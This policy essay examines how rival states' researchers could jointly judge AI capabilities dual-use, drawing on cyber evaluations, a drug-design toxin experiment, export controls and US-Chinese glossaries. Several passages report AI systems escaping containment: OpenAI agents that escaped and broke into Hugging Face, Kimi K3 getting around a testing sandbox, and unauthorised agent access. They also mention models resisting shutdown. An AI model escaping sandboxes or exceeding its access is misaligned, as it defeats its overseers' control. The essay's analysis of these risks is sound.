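# How AI researchers can jointly identify dual-use capabilities: dialogues, laboratory channels and their limits

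## Dual-use research and unofficial dialogue: the background

A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that serves both civil purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. Researchers in companies, universities and government institutes look for such capabilities. Some also meet colleagues from other organisations and countries, including rival states, and try to work out together which capabilities are dual-use, while their research stays civil. A joint finding is a judgement, made on agreed terms by researchers from two or more sides, that a named capability is, is not, or may be dual-use. A channel is any standing or repeated way for these researchers to exchange technical judgements.

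In practice, no single group has all the knowledge needed to judge whether an AI capability is dual-use. The first people to see what a new model can do are mostly civilian researchers, often at the company that trained it, while those who judge how an army or intelligence service could use it work in governments. Rival governments also have reasons to keep quiet about what they know. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), an analysis of possible US-Chinese agreements, lists the question of willingness to disclose capabilities among the obstacles to AI arms control.

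Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) with dual-use capabilities. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on its plan for the model, attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general programming skill, because a model that can understand and rewrite complex software can also find the weak points in it. Knowing about a weak point can help a defender fix the software or an attacker break into it. Anthropic therefore held the model back from general release and gave it first to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later reported that it had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

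The company's own staff were the first to see that the model could be used to attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that in internal testing they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and join these into a complete break-in. No public test was then hard enough to measure this skill. By late May academic researchers had produced two harder ones. The institutions that built them are American and German, and the outside launch partners are all American. A researcher in Shanghai could read the published scores. American and Chinese researchers would each hold only part of the evidence on whether such skills would matter to a military and how far Chinese models have come in the same direction.

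Such a test, called a capability evaluation, checks whether an AI system can do a specified task, here one that stands in for a harmful use. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that runs these evaluations. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22. Its results were still improving with more computing when the institute reached its budget, so the score is not an upper limit on its ability. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. For these reasons, the institute says it cannot be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. Governments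 and the firms that run real networks hold much of the knowledge about defences needed to test this further.

The score also doesn't measure uplift, the researchers' term for how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with the tools already available. Anthropic writes that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have "all dropped dramatically". That claim about uplift may well be right, but the British test measured the model working alone and did not compare people with and without it.

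### What "dual-use" applies to

The term "dual-use" has two senses, and writers on AI switch between them. The first, familiar from export control, covers anything that both civilians and armed forces can use. The second, common in biology, covers anything that can be used for both benefit and harm, whoever the user is. The senses differ because some harmful uses are not military, such as a criminal emptying bank accounts with the help of an AI system, and few people would call some military uses harmful, such as an army sorting its paperwork with one. War on the Rocks lists "back office" functions among the military applications of AI, next to intelligence analysis and targeting. The AI Security Institute relies on the second sense when it calls AI cyber capabilities dual use, because it means that they pose security challenges and can also improve defence.

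The difference matters a good deal in talks between rivals, who see each other as the danger when the worry is military use but may face the same danger when the worry is harm in general. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries are concerned about these capabilities reaching non-state actors, for biological weapons or for hacking. Researchers should presumably find it easier to agree on what a terrorist could do with a model than on what the other side's navy could do with it. The two worries overlap, though, because a criminal gang and a military hacking unit could exploit the same flaw in a hospital's network.

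Capabilities, models and items on export-control lists are also easy to confuse. An export-control list covers goods, software and technology that exporters need a government licence to send to certain countries or buyers. It usually describes them by technical features, so that exporters can tell whether a product is covered. Chips are the best-known case in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence. A capability such as finding software flaws comes from the model, the trained system that runs on the chip, and a model has many capabilities, most of them harmless.

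A capability is one thing that a model can do, and it does not fit well on a list. It can emerge as a by-product of training for something else, as it did at Anthropic. If it is as closely tied to the civil skill it grew from as Anthropic describes, a developer cannot easily remove it without damaging that skill. It also does not stay with one developer. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they expected models of Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months. This is a developer's forecast about its competitors, so it deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, a joint finding about one model would soon be out of date, while a finding about the capability would also apply to the next developer's model.

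### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. Track II talks are unofficial and take place between private individuals. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a public-radio report, describes a sprawling network of informal meetings, often run by think tanks or universities, that has supported official diplomacy for decades. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some officials attend.

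People in a Track II meeting cannot commit their governments to anything, which is much of its appeal. Edelman says that governments keep "total deniability" and can take up or drop any idea that comes out of the meeting. A more mundane reason, he says, is that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told KPBS that participants speak more candidly about sensitive issues, partly because they feel no need to reach a public consensus.

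Sacks's point applies less well to a meeting of scientists who want a joint finding, because such a finding is a consensus and does little good unless somebody outside the room hears of it. The participants therefore have to agree on who may see the result and how much of the discussion to share with it before they can count on the usual frankness. Unofficial meetings can also do only so much about quarrels between governments. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that runs such dialogues, told KPBS that they can buy time and prepare the ground for new engagements, but that they need some government support on both sides to work.

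Many unofficial meetings follow the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works, or who else was present. An engineer can call her own company's test badly designed without being named as the source. The rule does not protect secrets, because participants may repeat the information itself. It also leaves outsiders with weak evidence about what such meetings achieve, mostly the recollections of people who gave up their time to attend and have some reason to think well of them.

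A laboratory exchange is a more technical channel, in which the staff of two research laboratories work with each other directly, with their governments' consent where needed. They can run the same test on both sides or look at each other's equipment, whereas a Track II meeting mostly produces conversation and papers. AI companies already do something a little like this among themselves. Security researchers from three competing companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, contributed to ExploitGym, one of the two academic tests that Cheng and colleagues report on. All three companies are American, so their collaboration gives little indication of whether laboratories in rival states could do the same.

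Both kinds of channel can leak sensitive information. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two dangers. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge that helps others build more dangerous systems. The other is unintended capability disclosure, which means revealing how capable a government's or developer's systems are against its wishes. For example, a participant who mentions that her laboratory's model passes a certain test reveals something about its capabilities without explaining how to build such a model. Because disclosure can put the disclosing side at a disadvantage, participants and their governments often ask for reciprocity, the condition that each side match the other's disclosures or visits.

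### Who takes part

The participants are academics, AI company staff, people from government testing institutes, think-tank researchers and retired officials. Think tanks and universities organise many of the dialogues; the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, jointly run Edelman's. Retired officials know what a ministry would want to hear and whom to tell. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has taken part in Track II talks on military AI. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. When KPBS interviewed her in September 2026, she was about to take over the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several such dialogues. Company staff know the models best but also have the most commercial secrets to guard. The testing institutes can run evaluations themselves, and some have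 close ties to their country's security agencies. The British institute, for example, works alongside the National Cyber Security Centre. Institute staff are public employees, so a Track II meeting they attend in that role is strictly a Track 1.5 meeting.

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, and that few were technical experts or company employees. Xu and Sun, one at an American think tank and the other at Tsinghua, argue that this imbalance narrows the talk to geopolitics, and that scientists could turn it towards problems with technical answers, such as safety benchmarks and testing protocols. Their article is a short opinion piece that gives no head count, and the mix may have changed since 2024. Joint findings need people who build or test AI models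 for a living, but none of the four participants whom KPBS quoted two years later does. They were a former diplomat, a retired general and two policy specialists on China. Four interviews are weak evidence of the overall mix.

The United States and China dominate the subject because they lead the field and are also military rivals. Bessent, quoted in War on the Rocks, calls them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". AI researchers in many other pairs of countries also talk to each other, and this is much simpler between allies. Britain's institute, for example, tested an American company's model and published the results under its own name. Washington and Beijing have no arrangement this open. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and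 that Bessent expected it to cover methods for testing models before release. But the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation.

The United States and China enter the talks with unequal capabilities and different worries. Shanahan told KPBS that China sees itself as an underdog, and that he has lately heard Chinese participants concede that they are "not at parity" in some areas while insisting that the talks are too important to miss. KPBS also reported that American officials focus mainly on cyber vulnerabilities and losing control of AI systems, while Chinese officials focus mainly on regime stability and making their own hardware. The country that is ahead has more to lose by describing its best systems, and the other may not want to reveal how far behind it is.

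Wider dialogues also take place, chiefly under the United Nations. Its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held a global conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva in 2026, where Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, spoke together about their dialogue. Edelman had earlier served in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, whose members tried to anticipate where policy was going and to reach common understandings that governments could adopt or ignore. Such bodies include countries that would otherwise only receive rules made by others. But Edelman points out a weakness when it comes to identifying dual-use capabilities, which is that "intergovernmental" in UN usage generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. AI is largely a private invention, with a lot of help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it, so a strictly intergovernmental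 meeting leaves out most of the people who would be the first to notice a new capability.

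## What makes an AI capability dual-use

Almost any general AI skill could help someone do harm. A model that writes business letters can also write fraudulent ones, and a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army. Calling all such skills dual-use doesn't help researchers decide which ones to worry about. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) make a version of this objection by comparing AI with nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, two processes they describe as unique to bomb-making. They find no such line in AI, because the same system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

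The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, which scientists first tried to draw in 1946, is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors could enrich it further for bombs. Even so, nuclear inspectors know which plants to watch, and AI inspectors would have no equivalent.

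Official definitions have had the same trouble. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a widely applicable model that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. In 2024, IAPS thought the successors of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would probably qualify. By that reading, the order would have covered every leading model since, without identifying which of a model's many capabilities posed the risk. But it did contain two useful criteria, the seriousness of the risk and whether a model lowers the barrier for people who want to do harm, for instance by making it easier to acquire a chemical or biological weapon. Both work better when researchers apply them to a single capability than to a whole model.

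### Four tests

Researchers can put four questions to a capability:

1. **Uplift.** With the AI system, can a person do the harmful task more reliably, faster or more cheaply than the same person could with the tools already available?
2. **Severity.** How much damage would one successful harmful use do, in deaths, injuries or money, and how easily could the victims recover?
3. **Who gains.** Which people can now do the harmful task who could not do it before: novices, criminals with some skill, or states?
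4. **Restriction.** Can a developer or a government block the harmful use without taking the civil use away from the people who need it?

Uplift and severity decide whether a capability counts as dual-use, and both must be substantial. A model that makes minor fraud much easier doesn't qualify because the harm isn't severe enough, and a model that repeats library information about a terrible weapon adds little to the danger. The third test identifies who should be worried, and the fourth shows what anyone can do about it. Klyman and Piliero's objection concerns only the fourth test. They are right that harmful and civil uses are hard to separate, but this is true of nearly everything a general-purpose model does, so the other three tests have to distinguish dual-use capabilities from the rest.

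The result of the uplift test depends on which tools count as already available. Researchers can measure uplift in a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't, but they must first choose whether the second group may use a search engine, a published program or last year's model. That choice also becomes outdated. Once anyone can download a free model that does the harmful task, a new model that does it equally well gives no uplift over available tools, although the danger is as large as before.

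Rival states may also disagree about severity. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a list of six risks from AI, summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). He put political security first, meaning faked videos and machine-written rumours that hostile forces could use against China's political system and ideology. Cyber attacks came second. An American participant would probably consider some of the content that worries him ordinary political speech. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* (Beyond dualism), argues that such differences in how actors perceive a risk make them unequally willing to cooperate and raise the chance of friction. Measuring severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses avoids part of this disagreement but leaves out harms that one side cares about a great deal.

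The third test matters because the same help is worth more to some users than to others. A model that can break into networks lets a state with skilled hackers work faster, but it gives a novice an ability he never had. In April 2026, leading AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in London and signed a statement on this danger. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that on current trends non-state actors with limited technical ability could have some state-level means of cyber attack within a year. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and the people who made it met because they were worried. Still, signatories from both China and the West agreed on who would gain.

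A developer can restrict a capability by training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, or keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Klyman and Piliero point out that further training can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and that models only a generation behind the best are often free to download. A restriction may therefore work for only a year or two, but it can still be worthwhile because defenders can use that time.

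### Drug design

The best-known test of a dual-use capability in chemistry began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to give a talk on how such technology could be misused. The talk was for a conference the laboratory holds every two years on scientific developments that may affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reproduces part of the article that he, Fabio Urbina and two co-authors published about the result in 2022. They write that they had never thought about such misuse before, even though the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

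The company had a program that proposes new molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, the scientists reversed this scoring so that toxic molecules scored higher. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical warfare agents, and new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

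The company made none of the 40,000 molecules, and nobody in the project tested the predicted toxicity of the new ones on a real substance. The number is striking, but it is weak evidence of uplift. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" when the world already has enough of them. This is too strong as a dismissal of the whole experiment, but it is a fair point about uplift. Someone who wants a nerve agent can already find the names of several. They would still have to make it without poisoning themselves and then spread it, and a longer list of candidates helps with neither.

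A state with its own weapons chemists could gain more, because it could make and test what such a program generates, though it would need the help less. On the evidence of 2022, the severity is very high, and the uplift is doubtful for novices and unmeasured for experts. A careful group of researchers would therefore have reached the verdict "may be dual-use".

The harmful use is also hard to restrict. A program has to recognise poisons to avoid them, so removing that knowledge would make it worse at finding safe medicines. Ekins recommends limiting access instead, for example with waiting lists or an interface that lets the developer control how people use the model. This would have had a limited effect in his own case, because the company built its program on open-source software and similar software is readily available.

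How the finding came about is encouraging for joint work. The Swiss institute thought to ask the question because it knew the weapons, and the company knew the software. One of the article's four authors was a specialist from Spiez, writing in a personal capacity, and the institute reviewed the article before submission. The authors had already left out some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Ekins reports that publication led to much more engagement on dual use, including invitations from the White House and from a workshop of the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. He still asks whether the article should have been published. The partners were Swiss and American, so they had less to fear from each other than rivals would.

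### Finding software flaws

The case for calling a capability dual-use is stronger in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in some of its attempts. The institute's estimate of how long humans would need implies that skilled people can already carry out the same attack, so the model mostly saves them time. A novice could gain much more, because a model that carries out every step alone does not need a skilled operator. But the simulated network was undefended, so the result is far from showing that a novice could break into a well-run company.

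Anthropic's claim of a large uplift has support from a Chinese minister, Chen Yixin. In the article that etnet summarises, he writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber greatly lower the skill and money needed for an attack. Chen may have relied on what the American companies announced, in which case his statement is not independent evidence. If he did not, the agreement would be some evidence for the claim, because the two have different motives. Anthropic has a product to promote, and Chen wants stronger security controls at home.

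Severity depends on the target. A flaw in a computer game matters little, but an attack that stops a hospital can kill people. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack on a hospital. Researchers seeking a joint finding could reasonably do the same and judge a capability by what it can do to critical systems.

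Restriction is the hardest part, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws by the same methods. Anthropic instead restricts who the users are, which protects some defenders and leaves others waiting. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found tightly restricted American models less useful when it investigated a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. The restrictions hampered the victim of the attack, which instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.AI. Attackers can also download open-weight models and modify them with little oversight.

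The capability is also unlikely to stay confined to American models. The same newspaper reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around one of the British institute's testing sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain a model's actions. The incident gives Chinese researchers a reason of their own to take part in a finding on cyber capabilities, although it does not measure Kimi K3's performance on the 32-step network or show that the model equals Mythos Preview.

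### The control on "intrusion software"

Governments have already tried to restrict tools for breaking into computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which about 40 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, keep common export-control lists of arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls relating to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

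Under the definition, the software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

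The definition also fits many exploits, the code researchers use to show that a flaw is real. A researcher who explained an exploit to a software maker in another country could be exporting controlled technology, and might need a licence first. Companies that attack their customers' networks with permission, to find weak points, had similar worries about their tools. The drafters were targeting spyware sellers, but they described a technique that defenders also use.

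Security researchers noticed this quickly. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015 to put the controls into American law, researchers and companies sent in many critical comments. The department held the rules back, and the US government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Its delegation included technical experts such as Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's programme for paying researchers who report flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also replaced the loose wording about communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control".

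The repair took four years, which is long in computer security and would be very long in AI. Asking the researchers before adopting the text would have taken less effort. The repair worked because the new text took account of why people exchange the information, which a purely technical description could not do. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia also had to accept the change, when its relations with the United States were poor. This is modest evidence that rival states can agree on a distinction between attack and defence once technical experts have spelled it out.

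### Translation and logistics planning

AI systems help armies translate intercepted messages and plan deliveries of fuel and food. If any military use is enough to make a capability dual-use, both of these qualify. Chen Yixin writes that AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing its use for combining intelligence, supporting decisions and recognising targets in the US and Israeli conflict with Iran.

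Translation and logistics planning nevertheless fail most of the tests. Armies have employed translators and used planning software for decades, so AI mainly saves them time. A translated message or a delivery schedule does no damage until armed soldiers act on it. States gain the most, and they could already do this work. Only the fourth test raises concern, because no developer could block military translation without also degrading the translation that tourists and hospitals use. But the same is true of nearly all general skills, so it gives researchers no reason to single out translation.

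Better supply can decide a war, and the severity test misses this advantage because it looks at one harmful use at a time, while the advantage builds up over thousands of small tasks. But the advantage is like the one a country gets from good roads or a large truck industry. Rival researchers could agree that it exists and have nothing useful to recommend, short of giving up the civil technology.

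Ordinary capabilities can also do harm when they go wrong. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, relays a CNN story about a US naval patrol. An intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and American forces prepared to board the ship before an officer looked again and found that the report had been written with AI help. The details need some caution because the account is second-hand and the broadcaster has an interest in making the US military look careless. If the story is broadly right, a capability that fails most of the tests for dual use nearly caused a confrontation at sea.

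A finding about dual-use capabilities would not have prevented the ship incident, and a more capable chatbot might have identified the cargo correctly. The remedy is a rule about use, such as requiring an officer to check the evidence before anyone acts on it. Klyman and Piliero recommend rules of this type in general, because states can limit their behaviour even where they cannot contain a technology. One example they give is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Qi offers a way to tell which risks a technical finding suits, sorting risks by how high they are and how readily people can identify them. Readily identified risks are usually technical problems, while the others involve complex interactions and slow, indirect effects. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws, but the ship incident arose from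 how an analyst, a chatbot and a chain of command interacted.

### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

Once researchers agree that a capability is dual-use, they still have to decide what level of it is too dangerous. AI companies set written thresholds for this in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

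For cyber attacks, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition covers three of the four tests. By naming a year, OpenAI keeps the baseline from rising with each new model and making the next one look less remarkable.

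With a fixed threshold, a company commits itself before it has a finished product to sell, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word, at least if they can see the test results. But words such as "reasonably" and "meaningful" leave the company a lot of room for interpretation, and the tests behind the threshold become less useful as models improve. In the spring of 2026, a threshold of completing the British network would have separated the strongest model from all earlier ones. Once several models can complete it, that threshold will no longer show which is the most dangerous.

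Liu Chong argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to fix a lasting boundary between safe and unsafe. He directs a research centre on science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, which follows a report in the South China Morning Post, describes the article he published on 28 September 2026, days after the US-Chinese summit. Liu thinks the United States and China should instead build a system that tracks how the risks change and sets a matching level of response. They would start by agreeing on terms, so that governments, companies and researchers on both sides mean the same thing by a dangerous degree of autonomy or a security incident. Neither side would have to share model parameters or core technology.

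Researchers at Liu's institute differ on this. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is open to multilateral rules that cap the intensity of competition or draw "red lines". She also wants limits on military uses. Choi reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu would rather adjust the response as the risk changes than set abstract red lines. The two positions are compatible if Li's lines apply to what states do and Liu's system applies to what models can do.

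Liu is right about the speed, but his own examples require thresholds. For instance, he wants the two countries to settle when a developer should slow or stop training a model, and any answer to that is a threshold. A system that only tracks risk would also let each side keep saying it is too early to act. It is probably sensible to fix the questions and the date of the next review, and let researchers change the required scores at each review. OpenAI's baseline year would still be used to measure the total change, alongside a second comparison with the tools available at the time.

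Thresholds for incidents should be easier to agree on than thresholds for capabilities, because an incident has already happened and people can measure the damage. The two governments need an incident threshold for the AI channel they agreed to set up in September 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. One likely trigger, he suggests, is an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He also expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes, who would be well placed to review capability thresholds too.

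## How researchers can reach a joint finding

Two groups of researchers can be equally competent and honest and still disagree about whether the same model crosses a threshold, because they tested different tasks or asked for different amounts of proof. They can settle most of these choices before anyone sees a result, in seven steps:

1. Agree on terms.
2. Describe the harmful use.
3. Choose a safe task to stand in for it.
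4. Fix the rule for deciding.
5. Run the test, jointly or in parallel.
6. Report the result in an agreed form.
7. Record any dissent.

Medical researchers test new drugs in much the same way, because they too may have a stake in the answer. The most visible progress between American and Chinese researchers so far has been on terms.

### Agreeing on terms

In their unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) found that each team needed to know exactly what the other meant by its words. Each team wrote its own glossary, covering largely the same terms, rather than trying to write a common set of definitions. The first versions appeared in August 2024. The American team took the definitions in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) from government publications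 where it could, and stressed that none of them is official. The Chinese team based the definitions in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) on military dictionaries, national standards and a working paper that China had submitted to the UN.

The work is slow. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and that each side then defined nine of them. Brookings published its nine definitions a month later and added one more term in January 2026.

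The entries on autonomous weapons show why the teams did this work. The American entry covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if a human supervisor could still override it. The Chinese entry follows the UN working paper and divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it works without any human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways humans did not expect. A drone that picks and attacks targets on its own but has a working off switch is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition but cannot be an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition. Two delegations could both promise to give up "unacceptable autonomous weapons" and mean very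 different drones.

For dual-use capabilities, the entries on "loss of control" matter more. The American entry describes a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese entry, by the military-law scholar Li Qiang in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), covers this too. But it also includes a passage from a Chinese AI safety framework about extremists and terrorists who use a model to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. American researchers would normally call this misuse, because the model is still doing what its user tells it. If the two groups agreed to test for "loss of control", the Americans might check whether a model resists being switched off, and the Chinese might check whether it explains how to make nerve agents.

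Translation adds to the confusion, because the usual Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from attackers). The American glossary defines "dual-use technology" only in its civil-and-military sense.

Parallel glossaries leave all these differences in place. They were probably the right choice for a general reference work, since neither team had to abandon its own government's language. Researchers can also reach a joint finding without resolving the differences, by writing one working definition for a single test and avoiding the disputed words. For example, without agreeing on what "loss of control" means, they could ask whether a person with no laboratory training who uses a certain model can produce a virus from its published genetic sequence.

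It also helps to know which risks both countries already take seriously. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk. They read 44 policy and company documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, written mainly for domestic readers. Agreement was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users who know too little about how a system works, and weak only on privacy. Dangerous capabilities received a middle grade. Within that group, there was quite strong agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some on cyber attacks, and little on mass persuasion, which worried the American side much more.

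The American and Chinese documents agree on weapons, but they frame the danger differently, which would affect any joint test. The American documents focus on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what is available on the internet. The Chinese documents tended to treat the same danger as a kind of forbidden content. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank that tests models, listed hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The two approaches can give opposite results. A model that recites a textbook passage about a poison fails a content test, even though it gives no uplift to anyone who can find the textbook in a library. But a model can pass that test and still help a poisoner a great deal by answering a hundred innocent-looking questions.

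The grades are judgements, which two of the authors made independently before settling their disagreements by discussion. The American evidence is also narrow, since 161 of its 189 coded passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the order on AI that President Trump has since revoked. The Chinese position has moved since the researchers collected their documents in April 2024. The framework that Li quotes deals with terrorists gaining the ability to design, make and use such weapons, which is close to the American idea of uplift.

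### From the harmful use to a safe test

"Biological weapons" is too vague a description of harmful use to test. A testable description specifies who the user is, what they are trying to do, and what help they already have. Rivals should probably begin with users whom both governments fear, such as a novice who wants to make a virus. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a CISS essay collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) name biological misuse among the risks that neither country can manage alone. CISS had discussed misuse by non-state actors with Brookings in Munich that February, according to a report that Qi co-wrote.

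Nobody can responsibly test the harmful use itself, so researchers need a safe substitute with the same difficult steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public example, a randomised trial in the Boston area designed to test whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work behind making a virus. The researchers replaced the dangerous virus with a harmless, widely used laboratory virus that makes infected cells glow green.

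The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which chemicals on the inventory they needed. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

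This stand-in was easier than the real task in some respects, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, worked on a simpler DNA task, and practised the steps separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. It was harder in others, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask an expert for help, whereas the trial blocked email and messaging. Before a joint test, each side should list such differences and say in which direction it expects them to shift the result, so that neither side can wait to raise them until it sees a result it dislikes.

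Tests on a computer are cheaper, and two countries can repeat them exactly. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets AI agents practical problems in molecular biology, including a DNA design task with dual-use potential and a task in which the agent programs a laboratory robot. Software checks the answers against criteria fixed in advance. The agents matched or beat human experts, and the developers confirmed that one model's code for the robot task worked on a real robot. But like the British network test, *ABC-Bench* does not measure uplift.

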